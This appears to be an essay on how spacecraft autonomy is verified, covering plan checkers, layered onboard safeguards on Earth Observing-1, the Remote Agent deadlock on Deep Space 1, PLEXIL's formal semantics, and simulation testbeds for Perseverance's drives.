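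One constraint concerned the ion engine. Every idle period had to begin exactly when one thrusting period ended, and end exactly when another began. The planchecker split this into two queries, so that a failure would show which end of the idle period was wrong. One of them amounts to this:

*For every idle period x in the plan, there is a thrusting period y such that x ends when y starts.*

With 10 idle periods and 11 thrusting periods, this takes at most 110 comparisons.

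The planchecker reported more than whether a plan passed or failed. If a plan had no idle periods, the constraint held trivially, and the planchecker reported this separately because the plan had not tested the constraint. If a plan ended during an idle period, the report included a note that the next plan had to begin with thrusting. The planchecker also compared its results with the reasons the planner had recorded for each activity. A mismatch could reveal a mistake in the checker as well as in the plan.

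Feather and Smith first translated a few constraints by hand. But the model had more than 200, and they expected it to change, so they automated the translation. They could then regenerate all the queries after each change to the model, and this required a manual correction only once. People still had to adapt the loading program when the format of the plans changed.

Smith, an expert on the planner, used the planchecker on thousands of test cases, which would have been onerous to check by hand. A typical plan took about two minutes. Rejecting a plan during testing led only to an investigation, whereas rejecting one in flight would have left the probe without a plan.

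Feather and Smith do not report how many errors the planchecker found, but they describe genuine errors as "few and far between". During development, a long list of alarms usually meant that Feather had misunderstood the constraint language. He put deliberate mistakes into good plans to find out whether the planchecker missed errors.

### Errors that the planner and checker share

The planchecker took its constraints from the planner's model, so it could find errors in the search but not a missing constraint or a wrong number in the model.

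Engineers can reduce this weakness by writing some checks from another source. The planner's constraint language was so limited that the modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints. A single database query could express the original rule, so Smith wrote some of these queries by hand. They could expose mistakes the modellers had made in splitting a rule. Chien reports that the Remote Agent team also derived checks from flight rules.

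Separate code does not help if both programs receive the same wrong data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers controllers that rely on learned models of their surroundings, warns that a filter can repeat the planner's failure if the two share a corrupted camera stream or map. Similarly, if the planner and the checker both receive a battery estimate of 80% when the real charge is 50%, the planner may schedule a drive that the rover cannot finish, and the checker may approve it.

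Nuclear engineers face the same problem with digital controls. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system for automating mission-critical operations, their main concern about simultaneous failures is that identical copies share any software fault. The established defence is to use versions with different designs.

### Three layers on Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1 checked its commands on board at three levels. The planner CASPER scheduled activities over tens of minutes. An executive turned them into commands and reacted within seconds. Below it, the satellite's original flight software carried out the commands and provided fault protection.

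Before the flight, experts on each subsystem looked for ways the new software could harm the satellite. Chien writes that this safety review studied more than 80 of these. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that the team implemented every safeguard that took reasonable effort, so several often covered the same hazard. The table shows two examples.

| Who or what checks | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument faces the Sun |
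|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and turns it off if necessary | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

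The planner and the executive were not fully independent. The same team built both models from the same operations documents, and a program generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model, so both could contain the same mistake. Cichy and colleagues write that the cover of an imaging instrument must be open during calibration, but the planner code in their example requires it to be closed, and so does the check generated from that code. This may be only a slip in the printed example. If the satellite had flown with this mistake, the planner would have scheduled the calibration with the cover closed, and the executive would have confirmed that it was closed and continued.

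A generated check can still add protection because it runs after planning. The planner relies on predictions, while the executive tests the same condition against the satellite's latest data just before sending a command.

Fault protection was the most independent layer. Another team had tested the flight software before the planner existed, and the flight software treated commands from the new software like commands from the ground. But the modellers used the same list of fault limits as fault protection, so a wrong limit could have affected all three layers.

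For ground tests, the team added a safety monitor that read the actual commands. Its developers wrote it without knowledge of either model but took its constraints from the same safety review, so it would have missed any hazard that the review missed.

Even a rare shared error can cancel most of the benefit of extra layers. If three layers each miss one dangerous command in ten, independently of one another, only one in a thousand gets through. But if a shared mistake makes all three miss the same one command in a hundred, at least ten times as many get through.

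In flight, Tran and colleagues found that modelling errors were the most common cause of anomalies. They describe four anomalies in detail, including these two:

- On 1 April 2004, a bug in the flight software's time code made a successful image-processing step appear to have failed. CASPER had already committed to the next step, which depended on it, but the executive blocked the command. CASPER itself removed a similar step scheduled an hour later.
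- On 15 July 2004, the executive blocked a valid transmission of images to Earth. Its model required the radio's current and voltage to be at the correct level before it turned the radio on, but those readings were valid only once the radio was on. The testbed had no radio and always simulated the "on" values, so tests had not revealed the mistake. Operators started the transmission by hand.

In the July case, one check was wrong, but a correct constraint limited the damage by stopping the executive from deleting the images before they had reached Earth.

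None of the four anomalies involved a command that would have harmed the satellite. They are good evidence that the executive could block a command after the planner had approved it. They also show that each added layer can reject valid commands, but not how often the layers prevented damage.

### After the checker rejects a plan

A checker usually can't repair a plan it rejects, but it can report which constraint failed, and the planner or a person can use that information to try again. This works well with fixed rules because the same plan always gets the same result.

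Repeated attempts are riskier when the checker relies on a statistical test. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a test that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If a planner submits *k* different unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that the test accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. They propose calculating a set of permitted actions in advance and limiting the probability that the set contains any unsafe one. The planner can then submit any number of proposals without increasing that probability.

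Engineers who check each plan still need separate evidence that acceptable plans will arrive in time. The planner may return no plan to check, and a checker that rejected every plan would still meet the definition of a reliable checker, although the spacecraft would have no plan to execute. For Perseverance's scheduler, the proof that every run ends is part of that evidence. When a search fails, a certificate of unsolvability can show that no plan exists for that goal.

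Poor information can also force a checker to reject good plans. Suppose firm and loose sand look identical to a rover's sensors, and a drive is safe only on firm sand. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting the unsafe drive and the chance of rejecting the safe one then add up to at least 100%. If the checker accepts at most 5% of drives on loose sand, it must reject at least 95% of drives on firm sand. To do better, the rover needs a way to tell the two kinds of sand apart, such as a short test drive.

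When an onboard check rejects a plan, the spacecraft needs a safe fallback. Most spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they point their solar panels at the Sun and try to contact Earth. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, a fallback only has to keep the system safe, or make it safe again, by simple and verified means, so it does not have to match the planner's abilities.

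Safe mode would not be enough during an orbit insertion, because a spacecraft that only waits will fly past the planet. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fallbacks that only avoid a danger from those that can also complete the mission. For an orbit insertion, the fallback could be a command sequence that people checked before uplink.

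The checker also has to ensure that the fallback remains available while the plan runs. A solar-powered rover's fallback might be to stop and wait for instructions. A plan that leaves the rover in deep shade with an almost empty battery makes that fallback useless, even if the plan breaks no other rule.

### Formal methods as a boon or a bane

In his 2022 paper, Chien asks whether formal methods, such as model checking, are a boon or a bane for space autonomy. He sees a strong need for them because, as software becomes more complex, the number of test cases grows too large and design reviews require more expert time than a mission has available. Formal methods may then offer the best chance of reliable autonomy.

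He also describes four obstacles. Engineers have to write formal descriptions of the planner's algorithm and the conditions to check, and these descriptions may contain errors. Spacecraft problems combine geometry, continuous resources and several time scales, which many formal tools handle poorly. A complete search often takes too long. The work also requires rare skills. For example, world-class experts analyzed Curiosity's software for errors in how simultaneous tasks interact.

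These obstacles help explain why static analysers, which look for programming errors without running the program, were the only formal methods used on most of the software in Chien's survey, including Perseverance's scheduler. Chien still concludes that formal methods will be essential.

Checking each plan avoids some of the difficulty of verifying the planner, because engineers do not need a formal description of the search algorithm and the checker examines one plan instead of all possible ones. Engineers still have to correctly write the conditions a plan must meet and show that the checker applies them.

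That proof is more practical when the checker is small. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool called CopilotVerifier proved that the monitors' generated code was correct, and the team used randomised tests to look for crashes and excessive time or memory use. The proof does not show that the monitors' specification contains the right rules.

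*Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* (Badger, 2023) described formal contracts between the parts of the control system for Gateway, NASA's planned station in orbit around the Moon. Under these contracts, each part guarantees certain behaviour as long as its assumptions about the other parts hold. NASA planned to formally analyse this design.

### Runtime assurance up to 2026

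Runtime assurance applies an independent checker to commands during operation. A monitor passes safe commands from an unverified controller and changes or replaces unsafe ones. In the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, the monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the system approaches a safety limit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), about a US Air Force research programme, calls safe mode a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. The programme developed finer responses that let a spacecraft continue its mission after an unsafe command.

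Instead of replacing a command, a filter can make the smallest change to it that satisfies the constraints, for example by turning a camera slightly further from the Sun. This kind of repair suits angles and speeds better than a plan in which an activity has to move to another day.

Runtime assurance is especially relevant to neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues write that formal verification of neural networks still works only for small problems and short periods, so it is impractical for complex spacecraft control. They tested a neural network that chose where a small satellite in Earth orbit should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target, the network turned the sensor away and kept it at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

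The satellite stopped meeting the target requirement after about 1,250 seconds. When the team applied a separate watchdog program to the flight data, the performance it predicted for the network began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. This result is promising, but it comes from a single flight scenario. The team left its analysis of the guardrails, which enforce the limits, to a later paper, so the published results support only the network and the watchdog.

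More direct evidence for guardrails comes from aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter that kept an F-16 fighter within limits on altitude, acceleration and location, changing the human pilot's commands only when necessary.

These filters protect a vehicle from immediate dangers, but a safe command can still leave it unable to finish its plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on runtime assurance mostly concerns dangers such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether a car could still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget after a command. A rover needs a similar check, because a drive on safe ground can use energy the rover needs for the next relay pass.

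## Executing the plan correctly: the Remote Agent deadlock and PLEXIL

A plan can pass every check and still fail because of a mistake in the executive. This happened on Deep Space 1 in May 1999, when the Remote Agent's executive was carrying out a valid plan but never sent the command to stop the ion engine.

Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report* that the problem became apparent at about seven in the morning on 18 May, some 20 hours into the run. The executive had stopped making progress on the plan, although the rest of the Remote Agent was healthy. The probe was in no apparent danger, and either the operators or the onboard fault protection could disable the experiment with a single command.

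### How one task missed a signal

The executive ran several tasks at once, and a scheduler switched the processor between them. Two of these tasks, A and B, depended on each other. A waited for a signal from B, did its work and then signalled back. B could not continue until it received A's signal.

A signal wakes only a task that is already asleep. If B signalled while A was still busy, A would miss the signal, so the programmers added a counter that went up with every signal. Before going to sleep, A compared the counter with the value it had last recorded. If the counter had changed, A carried on without sleeping.

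This precaution could fail, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The comparison and the sleep were separate steps, and the scheduler could switch tasks between them. Suppose the counter is at 4, the value A last recorded.

| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the counter still at 4 and decides to sleep | Ready to run | 4 |
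| 2 | Has to pause before it falls asleep | Signals A, but A is not yet asleep | 5 |
| 3 | Still paused | Goes to sleep until A signals | 5 |
| 4 | Resumes and goes to sleep until B signals | Asleep | 5 |

The two tasks are now deadlocked, because each is waiting for a signal that only the other can send. The counter shows that a signal has arrived, but task A will not check it again until after waking.

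A would have noticed the new value if B had signalled before step 1, and the signal would have woken A if it had come after A fell asleep. The error could therefore occur only if the system switched tasks in the short interval between the comparison and the sleep. Programmers can prevent this with a critical section, which stops other tasks from interfering between the two steps.

### Diagnosis and a second run

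Although the plan was stuck, the executive could still carry out low-level commands from the ground. The team used these to collect information, then ended the run. By late that afternoon, the team had traced the problem to the missing critical section.

JPL reports that the software had run about 3,000 times on Earth without this error. Those runs would give 95% confidence that the chance of a deadlock was below one in 1,000 per run, but only if the flight resembled them. The timing of task switches depends on the operating system and the computer's other work, and the testers did not control it. Thousands of runs with similar timing may therefore be weak evidence of how the software will behave on a computer with slightly different timing.

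The engineers wrote a patch and, overnight, designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. The project accepted the scenario but decided not to send the patch, because the team had not tested it enough and the ground runs suggested that the deadlock was unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent's own review board had also become more cautious before the flight, as the time left to retest the whole system shrank. It rejected 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including six of the last ten.

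The ground runs gave little reason for confidence, since the deadlock had just occurred within 20 hours of flight. However, the team had also prepared a procedure that would achieve most of the objectives even if the deadlock recurred. An untested patch could have introduced a problem that the team had no such procedure for.

In the second run, on 21 May, a message about the ion engine disappeared between the flight software and the Remote Agent, so the Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues write that resending such messages at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

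### The same mistake in 1997

Two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN to search part of the executive for errors. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes this work.

The analysis covered the code that stops tasks from interfering with one another. If a task needs the camera to be on, for example, it locks that property in a table so no other task can turn the camera off. A monitoring task called the daemon compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's current state. If a locked property no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

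The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP, the executive's programming language, to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and properties. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took another week. They checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails, every task that depends on it stops.

SPIN's results led them to five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In the error that broke the first requirement, the daemon could interrupt a task while the task was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the code against such interruptions, but not the release itself.

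One of the other errors was in the daemon, which compared its event counters and went to sleep if there were no new events. If a property failed between the comparison and the sleep, the daemon would miss the signal, just as task A did in flight. The researchers recommended putting the comparison and the sleep in a critical section.

After the 1997 analysis ended, programmers repeated the mistake already corrected in the daemon in a different part of the executive, and that code failed in flight. The researchers had set out to evaluate model checking and did not have the resources to verify the whole executive. Reviewing new code for this pattern would have needed far less work than building another complete model, and it might have caught the error.

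### A weekend with Java PathFinder

On the Friday after the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames researchers the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error. The researchers knew only that the error involved an exchange of messages between two processes.

One group read the code, selected about 700 suspicious lines, and gave them to a second group without saying which error it suspected. The second group wrote a small model in Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder translated the model into SPIN's language. By Sunday, SPIN had found the deadlock.

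This is strong evidence that model checking can expose such an error once someone has isolated the relevant code, but weaker evidence that the researchers would have found it before the flight, because they knew something had failed and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

They also had to simplify the model, because the real counter could grow without limit. The model's counter returned to zero after 2, so three signals in a row would make it look unchanged. The researchers had not proved that the simplified model kept the original's errors. They later developed a tool that replaces the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the two counts are equal", and automatically calculates how each step affects those statements.

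Bernard and colleagues conclude that engineers should formally verify the Remote Agent's general-purpose programs, including the executive. The test campaign had focused on the domain models and exercised these programs mainly as a side effect. Missions that reuse them could share the cost of verifying them.

### Nodes and conditions in PLEXIL

Engineers can also reduce such errors by writing plans in a language with precise rules for what happens when several activities run at once. NASA developed one such language, the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL). People or automated planners can write a PLEXIL plan, which a program called an executive then carries out.

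A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. A list node groups other nodes, called its children, and can hold variables for them to use. At the ends of the branches, command nodes send commands to the spacecraft, assignment nodes change variables, update nodes send information to other programs, and empty nodes perform no action. A library call node runs a separately written plan.

A node begins as Inactive and becomes Waiting when its parent starts executing. It then passes through Executing and Iteration_Ended, after which it either waits to run again or becomes Finished. A list that is waiting for its children is Finishing, and a node whose execution the executive is aborting is Failing. Conditions determine when a node moves from one state to another, as the PLEXIL Group's *PLEXIL Semantics* (2021) explains.

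| Condition | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lets a waiting node begin | True |
| Skip | Makes a waiting node finish without running | False |
| Precondition | Must hold when the node begins, or the node fails without executing | True |
| Invariant | Must hold throughout execution, or the executive aborts the node | True |
| Exit | Aborts the node when it becomes true | False |
| End | Ends the node normally | Depends on the type of node |
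| Postcondition | Must hold at the end, or the node counts as failed | True |
| Repeat | Makes the node run again | False |

*Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language* (Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha, 2010) gives the example of a rover that drives one metre, takes a picture, adds one to a count and repeats. The picture node starts only after the drive node has finished. The outermost list's end condition becomes true if a wheel sticks or the count reaches ten.

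This end condition would not abort a drive already under way. Under the PLEXIL Group's rules, children that are executing when their parent's end condition becomes true continue until they finish. Aborting the drive as soon as a wheel sticks would require making "no wheel is stuck" an invariant. The executive would then abort the children without cleanup, so a command to turn off the motor heaters, for example, would have to be in a separate node outside the failed list.

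*A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* by Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu (2007) contains an earlier version of the plan, with the same ten-picture limit on the picture node but no explicit end condition. Under the default rules, the rover would take ten pictures, drive an eleventh metre and then stop making progress, because the picture node could never start again and the list would wait for it forever.

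PLEXIL helps with the kind of error that stopped the Remote Agent. A start condition can refer to a lasting state, such as "the drive node is finished", and the executive checks the condition when the node begins to wait. If the drive has already finished, the node can start immediately, so it does not need to be waiting when a signal arrives. Two nodes can still block each other if each may start only after the other has finished, but this would happen every time, so a single test of that part of the plan should reveal it.

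Lost messages remain a problem. When the executive aborts a command, its node stays in the Failing state until an acknowledgement arrives. If the acknowledgement is lost, as a message was on Deep Space 1, the node could stay there indefinitely.

A PLEXIL condition can be true, false or unknown, for example when a temperature reading is unavailable. In the 2007 rules, a node starts only if its precondition is true. According to the 2021 documentation, it starts if the precondition is "not False", which would include unknown. This may be loose wording, but engineers would need to find out whether a node can start when its precondition is unknown before relying on a precondition to keep a cold motor from moving.

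### From one node to a complete response

To define exactly what a PLEXIL plan does, Dowek and colleagues describe its execution through five relations, each of which builds on the one before:

1. The atomic relation describes one node moving from one state to another. An assignment node can change a variable at the same time. The 2007 version has 38 rules and the 2010 version has 42. If several rules apply to a node, a fixed order determines which one the executive uses.
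2. The micro relation moves every node that can change, all at the same moment.
3. The quiescence relation repeats these micro steps until no node can change any further.
4. The macro relation takes in an external event and then runs the plan to quiescence.
5. The execution relation repeats the macro relation *n* times, for a series of *n* time steps.

In the picture-taking plan, a message that the drive is complete is an external event. The drive node ends and becomes Finished, which allows the picture node to start and send its command. The plan can then do nothing more until another event arrives. These changes take several micro steps, which together make up one macro step.

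The 2021 documentation uses some of these terms differently. In it, a macro step can end as soon as an assignment executes or a command is ready to send, and the complete response to an event is called a quiescence cycle. The examples below use the terms as the papers do.

### Two assignments in the same step

Suppose *x* is 1 and *y* is 2. One node assigns *x* := *y*, and another assigns *y* := *x*. An ordinary program would run the assignments one after the other, so the first would change the value that the second reads. Both variables would end up as 2 or both as 1, depending on the order.

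*A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language* (Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues, 2012) uses a PLEXIL plan in which a list called Exchange contains two assignment nodes, SetX and SetY. Once Exchange's start condition is true, the two nodes exchange the values.

| Micro step | Exchange | SetX and SetY | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | Waiting | Inactive | 1 | 2 |
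| 1 | Executing | Inactive | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Executing | Waiting | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Executing | Executing | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Executing | Iteration_Ended | 2 | 1 |

Let π be the set of all nodes and variables after micro step 3. The atomic relation replaces one part of π for each assignment:

- *P*₁, which contains SetX and *x* = 1, becomes *Q*₁, which contains SetX in its new state and *x* = 2.
- *P*₂, which contains SetY and *y* = 2, becomes *Q*₂, which contains SetY in its new state and *y* = 1.

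Both replacements use the values in π, so neither assignment affects the other. The micro relation then makes them together:

π′ = (π \ (*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂)) ∪ *Q*₁ ∪ *Q*₂

The backslash removes *P*₁ and *P*₂ from π before *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ replace them. The plan also has the invariant *x* + *y* = 3, which holds before and after the exchange. If the assignments ran in sequence, the sum would become 4 or 2, and the executive would have to abort the list.

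Each assignment node has a priority, which the executive uses when two nodes write to the same variable. Suppose one node sets the variable *mode* to "stop" because the battery is low, while another sets it to "drive". The executive applies only the assignment with the higher priority. If the priorities are equal, it applies neither, and *mode* keeps its old value.

This rule makes the result predictable but not necessarily safe. If *mode* was already "drive" and both nodes had the same priority, the request to stop would have no effect. Whoever writes the plan has to give the safety response a higher priority or prevent the two nodes from running at the same time.

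### Determinism and its assumptions

The main result in the 2007 paper is a theorem that a PLEXIL plan is deterministic if the sequence of readings from the outside world is fixed. If *n* macro steps from the same plan and readings can lead to external values Γ′ and internal state π′, and also to Γ″ and π″, then Γ′ = Γ″ and π′ = π″.

Engineers can record a rover's sensor readings during operation and replay them in a simulator, where the plan should behave as it did on the rover. The Remote Agent's engineers could not count on this, because the same inputs could lead to success or deadlock depending on when the scheduler switched tasks.

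A second theorem shows that, in periods without external events, the plan's behaviour is predictable even if nobody knows how the outside world is changing. The proof assumes that such changes reach the executive only between macro steps. In practice, the executive queues events and processes them one at a time. It also reuses its first reading of each external variable for the rest of the macro step.

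Dowek and colleagues illustrate this with a plan that reads a temperature, runs a loop ten times and reads the temperature again. In PLEXIL, the two readings are always equal, because the whole plan runs within one macro step. If the executive took a new reading after every micro step, the readings could differ. The first theorem would still hold for that version of the language, but the second would not.

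If the temperature becomes unsafe while the executive is still responding to an earlier event, the plan will keep using the old reading until the next macro step. The PLEXIL Group acknowledges that some steps may use stale data.

The theorems also do not establish the order in which commands from the same step reach the hardware. According to the documentation, the order is unspecified when several nodes can execute in one cycle, so the plan must specify it if it matters. For example, if a heater must switch on before a motor moves, the motor's node needs a start condition that requires the heater to be on.

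Determinism also does not guarantee that a response will end. A node that adds one to *x* and repeats while *x* is at least zero will run forever if *x* starts at zero. The macro step would never finish, and the executive could not respond to the next event. Dowek and colleagues present two versions of the language that prevent this by limiting how much the executive does in one macro step, but the executive may then stop before the plan has fully responded to an event. The PLEXIL developers debated this choice intensively.

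### Proofs in PVS and experiments in Maude

Dowek and colleagues checked these results with PVS, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their work included 172 lemmas and 1,523 lines of specification.

The researchers had also hoped to prove that two plans with no names in common always behave the same together as they do separately, but they could prove this only under certain assumptions about how the executive recognises external events. The actual executive did not meet those assumptions because, to save work, it checked whether a changed variable appeared in the plan. It may still have combined plans correctly, but the theorem did not guarantee it.

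In a 2010 study, Dowek and colleagues instead wrote PLEXIL's rules in Maude, a system that can execute formal definitions, and ran a wide variety of example plans. Maude applies rules one at a time, so a direct translation of the exchange plan could have let one assignment change a value before the other read it. They therefore had Maude use the old state to calculate and store all the changes before applying any of them. They proved that this procedure gives the same result as simultaneous steps if the rules for single nodes are deterministic.

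The experiments exposed two defects in the formal definition of the language:

- The rules for assignment nodes allowed some assignments to take effect one after another when they should have been simultaneous.
- Some rules for list nodes lacked detail, which could make plans loop forever when they should have ended.

The PVS proofs had not revealed either defect, and neither contradicted a property the researchers had proved. A language can be deterministic and still give the wrong answer. For example, if the executive always ran simultaneous assignments in alphabetical order, the exchange plan would give *x* = 2 and *y* = 2 every time. To find that mistake, the designers would have to compare the result with what they intended. The designers adopted corrections for both defects in the next version of the definition.

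These were errors in the language's definition, and the 2010 study does not report whether NASA's executive also contained them. An executive can also have errors that the definition does not, and if programmers write it with several tasks, these could include a gap like the one in the Remote Agent. Engineers can look for such differences by running the same plans in the executive and in Maude and comparing the results.

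### Checking and using PLEXIL plans

Rocha and colleagues built a graphical tool called PLEXIL5 that lets engineers check plans without learning Maude. An engineer can go through a plan one micro step at a time, go back, and change the external readings. The tool can also check invariants, preconditions and postconditions automatically, and display a trace if one fails.

Engineers can add their own properties in temporal logic. For the exchange plan, one such property is that the invariant always holds and the list eventually finishes. The plan starts only if an external value, *T*, is greater than 10. If *T* stays at 2, the list never finishes and the check fails, although the plan contains no mistake. If *T* is 11, the check should pass. The result depends on the readings the engineer supplies, so a pass for one set does not cover every situation a rover might encounter. PLEXIL5 can choose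 readings at random from a specified range, making it easier to try many.

Most published examples are fairly small. By 2007, developers had demonstrated PLEXIL's basic capabilities on plans of up to 2,000 lines, and Whalen (2014) reports that engineers had used the Maude model checker on small plans. Rocha and colleagues list robotic rovers, a prototype Mars drill and demonstrations of automation for the International Space Station among PLEXIL's uses. These uses show that the language can control real equipment, but they don't amount to a flight record like that of Perseverance's scheduler.

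PLEXIL continued to develop after the main work on its formal definition. NASA Langley's *Formal Semantics of PLEXIL* lists publications from 2007 to 2012, while the PLEXIL Group's *PLEXIL Reference* dates from March 2023. The reference includes the exit condition, which the earlier papers do not define, so their proofs do not cover it. It also describes Standard PLEXIL, a fuller language for people to write in, which software translates into Core PLEXIL, the smaller language that the formal definition covers. An error in that translation could change a plan before it reaches the executive, which could then execute the altered plan while following every rule of Core PLEXIL.

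## Simulating commands before uplink, and the AI-planned drives of December 2025

Engineers may find mistakes in a rover's commands, whatever caused them, by first running the commands on Earth. They use a copy of the flight software connected to simulated wheels, heaters and cameras. The copy reacts to each command much as the software on Mars would, so it can expose mistakes that a rule checker would miss because nobody wrote a rule for them.

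The benefit depends on using the real code, because a model of the code contains only the behaviour its programmers knew about and chose to include. A simulator for Spirit and Opportunity ran the rovers' guidance and pointing software directly instead of a model of it, and Tech Briefs reports that this improved the simulator's fidelity.

### A turn that the rover refuses

When a fault occurs during a drive, Perseverance's software stops the rover and rejects further driving commands until the command sequence clears the fault, according to *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023). Reaching the cutoff time also counts as a fault, although autonomous drives normally end this way.

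Suppose a team wants the rover to drive until 13:50 at the latest and then turn to face an outcrop. If the drive reaches that time limit, the software raises a fault that blocks the turn until a command clears it, and the team has forgotten to include that command. The sequence passes a syntax check because every command in it is valid, and no flight rule forbids a turn after a drive. In the simulation, the drive reaches the time limit, the software raises the fault, and the turn never happens.

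If the simulated rover reached its target at 13:30, the turn would work and no fault would occur, so the simulation would not reveal the mistake. A single simulation follows only one course of events, so the engineers would need another run with a slower drive.

Some errors in the flight software are also hard to reproduce. According to Verma and colleagues, engineers found a race condition after an unexpected reboot during a drive on Mars. A race condition is an error that depends on the order in which tasks run, and one had also stopped the Remote Agent. Another bug had a small chance of ending any drive until a software update corrected it in autumn 2021. If such a bug appeared in 2% of simulated drives, engineers would need 35 runs for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

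### Testbeds from a laptop-sized model to a second rover

Parjan and Gaines describe four testbeds that JPL used for the On Board Planner. The table adds what each one leaves out.

| Testbed | What it contains | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| plansim | The scheduling algorithm and basic execution of a plan | How the rest of the flight software responds |
| Workstation Testset | The flight software with simulated hardware, at about six times real speed | How fast the software runs on the rover's processor |
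| Mission System Testbed | Two real flight computers, but no actuators | How motors and joints respond |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Martian gravity, soil and cold, or the wear on the rover on Mars |

Engineers use plansim to correct a test case before they spend time on a more detailed simulation. Plansim can quickly show that a drive does not fit between two other activities, but it cannot show that the drive's command sequence will fail.

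The Workstation Testset can do that, and several people can use it at once because it needs no flight hardware. They can pause the simulation and step through it. A two-and-a-half-hour drive takes about 25 minutes to simulate, and a complete sol takes just over four hours. Simulating a full sol would use up most of a planning day, which averages six and a half hours, so a team could not simulate many versions before uplink.

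A real flight computer runs at its own speed, so running the same sol on it takes a full sol. The Mission System Testbed also represents heating more accurately, which matters most for hardware that stays active while the rover's main computer sleeps. When no actuators are attached, a command to turn a wheel moves nothing, and a jammed wheel can appear in the test only if someone simulates the jam.

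Tests on the Earth rover can reveal physical problems, such as a motor drawing too much current or a cable catching. But the rover weighs more than two and a half times as much as it would on Mars, which changes how its wheels press into sand. There is also only one such rover, and each test takes as long as the activity would on Mars.

### Rover planners and the simulated drive

Rover planners, the engineers who write Perseverance's driving and arm commands, need a simulator between these testbeds. Verma and Leger presented one in 2019, called SSim, for the robotics part of the flight software. SSim models how the rover moves, whereas plansim models when activities run.

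Perseverance's robotics teams send hundreds or thousands of commands for nearly every sol. On a driving day, the rover planners lay out waypoints on a map of the terrain and simulate the drive, which reveals errors in the commands. According to Verma and colleagues, the planners also use the terrain and the simulation to set each drive's limits on the rover's tilt, heading and suspension angles. During the drive, the rover's software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second and for several others about once per metre.

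The simulation provides some protection even when its terrain is wrong, because a large enough difference from its prediction ends the drive. Suppose the simulated rover never tilts by more than 14 degrees, and the planners set the limit at 18. If a wheel climbs a rock that was missing from the map and the tilt reaches 18 degrees, the real rover stops. With a limit of 30 degrees it would continue, and with a limit of 15 it would stop more often, perhaps for a harmless stone.

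This happened fairly often in the rover's first 562 sols. Of the 163 drives the team attempted, 15 (9%) ended in faults that simulation and planning had not anticipated. The 9% covers several kinds of fault, including software errors, so it is not an error rate for the simulator alone.

### Rocks, soil and wear outside the simulation

A simulator needs the height of every point a wheel might touch. The HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs the surface at 0.3 metres per pixel (*Automatic Data Processing for Space Robotics Machine Learning*, 2023). A rock 30 centimetres across fills about one pixel. Rover images show much more detail, but only of ground visible from where the rover stands, and rocks can hide the ground behind them.

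The problem is greater on the Moon. *RSIM Lunar Surface Simulator* (Allan, 2025) states that the simulator for NASA's lunar rover VIPER needed terrain at least 20 times finer than the best available data. If this means 20 times finer in each direction, the simulator needed 400 heights for every one that an instrument had measured, and software had to fill in the other 399 with invented values.

Invented detail is useful for testing a navigation system. *MarsLab* (2026) presents a Mars rover simulator that adds modelled rocks and craters to terrain, some of it measured by HiRISE. It can reproduce the same scene with different lighting or dust, so researchers can test one change at a time. Running many such scenes could show how often a rover gets stuck on a certain kind of ground, but not whether a real rock is hidden behind the next ripple.

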